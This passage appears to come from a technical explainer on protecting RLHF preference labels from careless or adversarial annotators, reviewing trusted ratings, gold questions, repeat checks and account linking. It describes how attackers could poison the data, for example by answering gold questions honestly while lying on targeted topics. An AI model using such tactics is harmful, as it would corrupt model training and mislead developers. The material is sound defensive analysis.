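If there are about as many raters as responses, the number of ratings needed from each rater and from the operator does not grow with the size of the crowd. The number for each rater is proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), and the number for the operator is proportional to ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²). With α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to about 740,000 and 840. The actual requirements also depend on constants, and Steinhardt and colleagues think the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that recovery is possible in principle, but it offers little assurance when annotators supply 19 labels each.

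If reliable raters are a minority, no algorithm can work without trusted ratings. Suppose 40% of raters are honest, and they score responses 1 to 3 highly and responses 4 to 6 poorly. An adversary with another 40% of the accounts copies their rating patterns but shuffles the responses, so that 4 to 6 score highly and 1 to 3 poorly. The two groups are equal in size and internal agreement, so the ratings alone can't show which is honest. One trusted rating of response 1 is enough to tell them apart. The operator should rate last, because adversaries who knew which responses the operator had rated could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

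Because "reliable" means ranking responses as the operator would, the method treats anyone with a different ranking as unreliable. A secular operator whose crowd is 60% religious and 40% secular would recover the secular ranking of replies to grieving people and discard the religious majority's.

### Recovering one group's preferences

Trusted answers can also come from a group whose preferences the operator wants to learn. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, use a few such answers to recover the group's preferences from a large dataset that does not record who belongs to it. In their example, a company has old market research in which each customer judged a few products, and it wants to know what full-time students like. It hires some students to judge a small random selection of the products. Combining their answers with the old data reveals students' preferences on nearly all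 the products, even if every other customer was lying.

Suppose each customer judged two products. Of those who judged products 1 and 2, 40% liked both, 35% liked neither, 15% liked only the first and 10% liked only the second. If students make up more than a quarter of customers and never make mistakes, more than a quarter of customers must have given the students' true pair of answers. Only "both" and "neither" are that common, so students must like both products or neither, and we can infer whether they like product 2 from one trusted answer about product 1.

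There are four possible patterns for two products, and they can't all be more common than one in four, so every pair of products rules out at least one pattern. Applying all these exclusions together leaves a limited number of substantially different answer lists, and the trusted answers choose among them. With r labels per person there are 2ʳ patterns. If members of the group make independent errors with probability p, recovery works when the group's share α satisfies

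α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

At or below this limit, the other annotators can answer so that every pattern is equally common, and the dataset then contains no information about the group. The last column of the table gives nʳ, the approximate crowd size the method needs for n = 100 comparisons.

| Labels per annotator | Minimum group share, no errors | Minimum group share, 10% errors | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
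| 2 | 25% | 31% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 1 million |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10²⁰ |

The method is therefore impractical for the very small groups in the bottom rows. The number of trusted answers needed does not grow with the number of comparisons, but it can be large. For the fast version of the algorithm, it grows roughly as 2²ʳ/ε, where ε is the share of comparisons the algorithm may get wrong, and it exceeds a million at r = 10. A much slower version needs roughly r/ε. The errors may fall on any comparisons, so with ε = 0.05, the algorithm could get all the distinctive answers wrong for a group that differs from the majority on only 4% of comparisons and still meet its guarantee.

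With either method, whoever supplies the trusted ratings determines which group's answers the operator recovers. If colluders supplied them, the operator would recover the colluders' answers, so one place on the trusted panel may help an attacker more than many ordinary accounts. An operator who wants to protect several groups could recruit a panel from each and run the recovery once per panel, but would have to verify that panel members belong to the groups they claim.

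### Gold questions

Gold questions check each annotator individually against trusted answers. A wrong answer to a factual question is evidence of carelessness, ignorance or deceit, but a "wrong" answer to a question of value shows only that the annotator disagrees with whoever set the question.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, give a formula that makes the difference concrete. An annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If a careful annotator would choose A with probability p, and an expert would choose A with probability q, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

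1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When a careful annotator and the expert each choose A with probability 0.95, they agree 90.5% of the time, while a guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time. When both probabilities are 0.7, the careful annotator agrees only 58% of the time, so telling the two annotators apart takes many more questions. A careful dissenter who chooses A with probability 0.1 when the expert's probability is 0.9 agrees only 18% of the time, and so scores far below a guesser.

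On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish careful work from work that includes some guessing. This holds even if the expert knows the true probability of every choice. The fourth dataset has clearer preferences and needs far fewer checks.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), recommends gold questions that have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary comparisons. An operator can find them by running a reward model over the dataset and taking the comparisons on which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets tested, the reward model matched more than 90% of the existing preference labels in the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

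They then paid 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific to choose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half saw the same two with an added instruction to pick a particular response. Anyone who got both gold questions right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The table gives accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

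| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Passing was a sign of better work in both conditions. The four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance, since there were only 45 people in each condition. The researchers also chose the other seven comparisons for their clear answers, so the test provides little evidence about contested ones.

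A reward model can also be confident about a comparison that isn't a question of fact. A model trained on majority preferences will be confident about values that most annotators share, so annotators who hold other values could fail gold questions chosen by its confidence. One comparison in the experiment asked about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first response said that no legal way exists, and the second listed options such as public-domain works and educational use. An annotator could sincerely consider the second response just as safe, and more accurate.

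In the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues use, annotators weigh the bonus against the effort of earning it, so they aim only slightly above the pass mark. The chance that someone working at the intended level narrowly misses the bonus therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n ln n) for n gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces that expression from 0.11 to 0.05. If annotators did not adjust their effort, the chance would fall exponentially. Paying in proportion to the average score gets closer to the ideal contract as n grows, but gives the operator less precise control over effort. Under either scheme, rewarding the "right" answer to a question about values gives dissenters a financial reason to hide their views.

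An adversary cares about the trained model's behaviour and may take the bonus as well. Annotators who recognise the gold questions can answer those honestly and lie elsewhere. Hiding the gold questions helps against indiscriminate lying. Someone who lies on a random 5% of comparisons has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 hidden gold questions. Someone who lies only about religion passes all 20 if none concerns religion, and contested subjects tend to be left out because gold questions need a certain answer. The operator can add factual questions on subjects that an attacker might target, such as a comparison in which one reply recommends a product but misstates its price. This would catch an adversary who favours the product every time, but not one who answers correctly when the facts clearly count against it.

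Gold questions can still help the operator avoid downweighting dissenters. Someone who answers 20 factual questions correctly and then prefers secular replies to messages about grief is clearly not clicking at random, so the operator has a reason to keep those labels at full weight. But the same reasoning applies to a targeted adversary who answers the factual questions correctly.

### Repeated questions

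Asking an annotator the same question twice requires no correct answer. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose for this test, the two answers agree with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where η is again the probability of considering the comparison carefully and δ measures how much a careful annotator wavers. The majority's preference does not appear in the formula, so a dissenter with settled views does as well as anyone else. According to their calculations, repeated questions usually need fewer checks per annotator than an expert does, especially when preferences are close to evenly divided.

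The test works best if the platform swaps the order of the two responses when it repeats the question. The table shows how often different annotators would choose the same response again.

| Annotator | Same order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Random spammer | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicks the left-hand response | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |
| Careful but undecided (η = 1, δ = 0.2) | 90% | 90% |
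| Decisive but guesses a fifth of the time (η = 0.8, δ = 0) | 90% | 90% |
| Dissenter with settled views | 100% | 100% |
| Label flipper or targeted adversary with a fixed rule | 100% | 100% |

Agreement depends on η and δ only through the product η(1 − δ), so the formula cannot distinguish an undecided annotator from one who guesses. A bonus for consistency would also encourage people to follow a simple rule that requires no reading, such as picking the longer response.

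Real annotators are often inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in PRISM who had scored nearly identical prompts differently. Of the 683 pairs of ratings they found, 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the other differences may have been justified. In 44 cases the same person had scored the same response from the same model, and the average difference was 35 points. One annotator rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

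Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these 44 cases reflected no real preference, because nothing in the content could explain the change. Another 14 involved responses that people could reasonably judge in more than one way, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. The person who scored that answer 87 and then 54 may have liked its balance at first and later found it evasive.

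Different wording has a similar effect. The same researchers compared each annotator's ratings of three pairs of equivalent prompts in *PluriHarms*, a dataset of harm ratings that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected. The two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version. An operator who removed everyone with a gap above 30 points on a single pair could thus lose about one person in six, with no sign that any of them were adversaries.

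Repeating questions adds little to the cost of a large project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, and calculate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But they also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would roughly double the work for someone with 19 comparisons, the PRISM median.

### How much filtering for consistency changes

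The 18.6% figure given earlier for harm majorities reversed by removing inconsistent annotators comes from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that this filtering shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures need some explanation.

The filter judged consistency by comparing each person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than by repeating questions. It divided the variance of the person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings, and classed the half of annotators with the higher ratios as inconsistent. But different prompts on one theme can deserve different ratings. A person who rates every privacy prompt at 80 has a ratio of zero, while one who carefully separates harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones could have a ratio near or above 1, even if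 both would repeat every answer exactly.

To measure the effect on majorities, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a judgment of harm. Removing the less consistent half of annotators before drawing changed the majority on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, compared with drawing from everyone. Removing the more consistent half instead changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably the source of the published figure. Similarly, the 13.2-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by about 6.6 points.

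These effects are still large, but the dataset makes large effects more likely. Li and colleagues had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts, and deliberately chose prompts that people would disagree on. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a few votes can easily change the majority.

Filtering for consistency also makes the data stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. This is an improvement if the permissive annotators were careless, but it removes a point of view if some of them sincerely saw less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model. They also note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid preference, since a person can consistently apply an unusual reading of "helpful".

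### Written reasons

Asking annotators to explain their labels gives the operator something to assess besides the labels themselves. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four trained annotators to decide, for each of 500 sentence pairs, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 explanations without seeing who had written them.

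The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error only if the annotators who gave it upheld none of their explanations for it, which was true of 129 of the 878 distinct labels. This protects dissenters, because a minority label is not counted as an error if an annotator who gave it still finds their reason convincing.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data and found that the definition matters a great deal. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own answer were about a third lower. A filter based on consensus would therefore have removed many answers that the annotators still defended.

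Other annotators' judgments of the explanations were less dependable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from least to most often accepted, based on the other annotators' judgments of the explanations, to test whether errors would rank first. Average precision, which would be 100% for a perfect ranking, was 46.5%. Ranking by how many of the four annotators had chosen each label gave 40.8%, GPT-4 scored 31.3% in this 2024 test, and a random ranking gave 14.7%. Of the 100 labels that the other annotators supported least, 47 were errors. Nearly all the rest were valid labels on items with more than one defensible answer, so an operator who removed all 100 would have discarded about as many valid labels as errors.

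Whether an explanation is approved also depends on who judges it. In the model that Chew and colleagues fitted, a typical explanation had about a 90% chance of approval. Their estimates imply a chance of about 77% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and about 97% with a judge one standard deviation more lenient. Some pairs of annotators were also consistently more receptive to each other's reasoning than their general strictness would explain.

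None of the four annotators was trying to deceive. An adversary can write a plausible reason for a false label, or have a language model write one, and can defend it a month later. Reasons also take time to collect. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item in total. Reasons may be most useful when an operator has already flagged someone for dissent and wants to know whether their labels reflect a coherent view.

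### Timing, linked accounts and matching answers

Very fast work can show that an annotator did not read the responses. Aroyo and colleagues used suspicious speed as one sign of spam in DICES-350, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast annotators, but neither group measured how often these flags are correct. Someone with firm views may answer a familiar question quickly, and an adversary can wait before clicking. Speed is therefore a better reason to review an account than to remove it. Chew and colleagues suggest recording the time spent on each task so that researchers can separate temporary inattention from an annotator's stable tendencies.

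Shared payment details, devices or network addresses may indicate that one person controls several accounts, but family members or contractors in the same office may also share them. Even a confirmed link does not show that the labels are false. It does allow the operator to apply one cap to all of that person's labels, so the person cannot avoid the cap by splitting them between accounts.

Identical answers are weak evidence of copying when most people would give them anyway. Two careful people who agree on 98% of easy comparisons will match on all 20 of a set about two-thirds of the time. Shared mistakes on factual questions are stronger evidence. If two people answer 20 two-way questions independently, each with a 10% error rate, they have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing three or more mistakes. But a crowd of 1,000 contains almost 500,000 pairs, so if everyone answered the same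 20 questions, about 500 pairs would share that many mistakes by chance. Questions that mislead many people in the same way would produce even more matches. Copied text in written answers is harder to explain innocently, and it helped identify spammers in the MTurk survey.

Even clear evidence that annotators coordinated does not establish whether they were sincere. Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators may consistently agree because they use the same shortcut, such as relying on how many words two sentences have in common, or because they learned from the same guidelines. People who share a faith or politics can also agree without having met. If a congregation encourages its members to sign up as annotators, they may discuss the questions beforehand and still each report what they believe.

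Such a group can distort the data by being overrepresented, which calls for a different remedy than lying does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators come from a community that makes up 2% of the population the developer wants to represent. Giving each of them a weight of about 0.18 reduces the community's influence to 2% without erasing its view. To do this, the operator needs to know the community's true share but not whether its members are sincere. However, if one hired attacker controls all 100 accounts, even 2% is too much influence.
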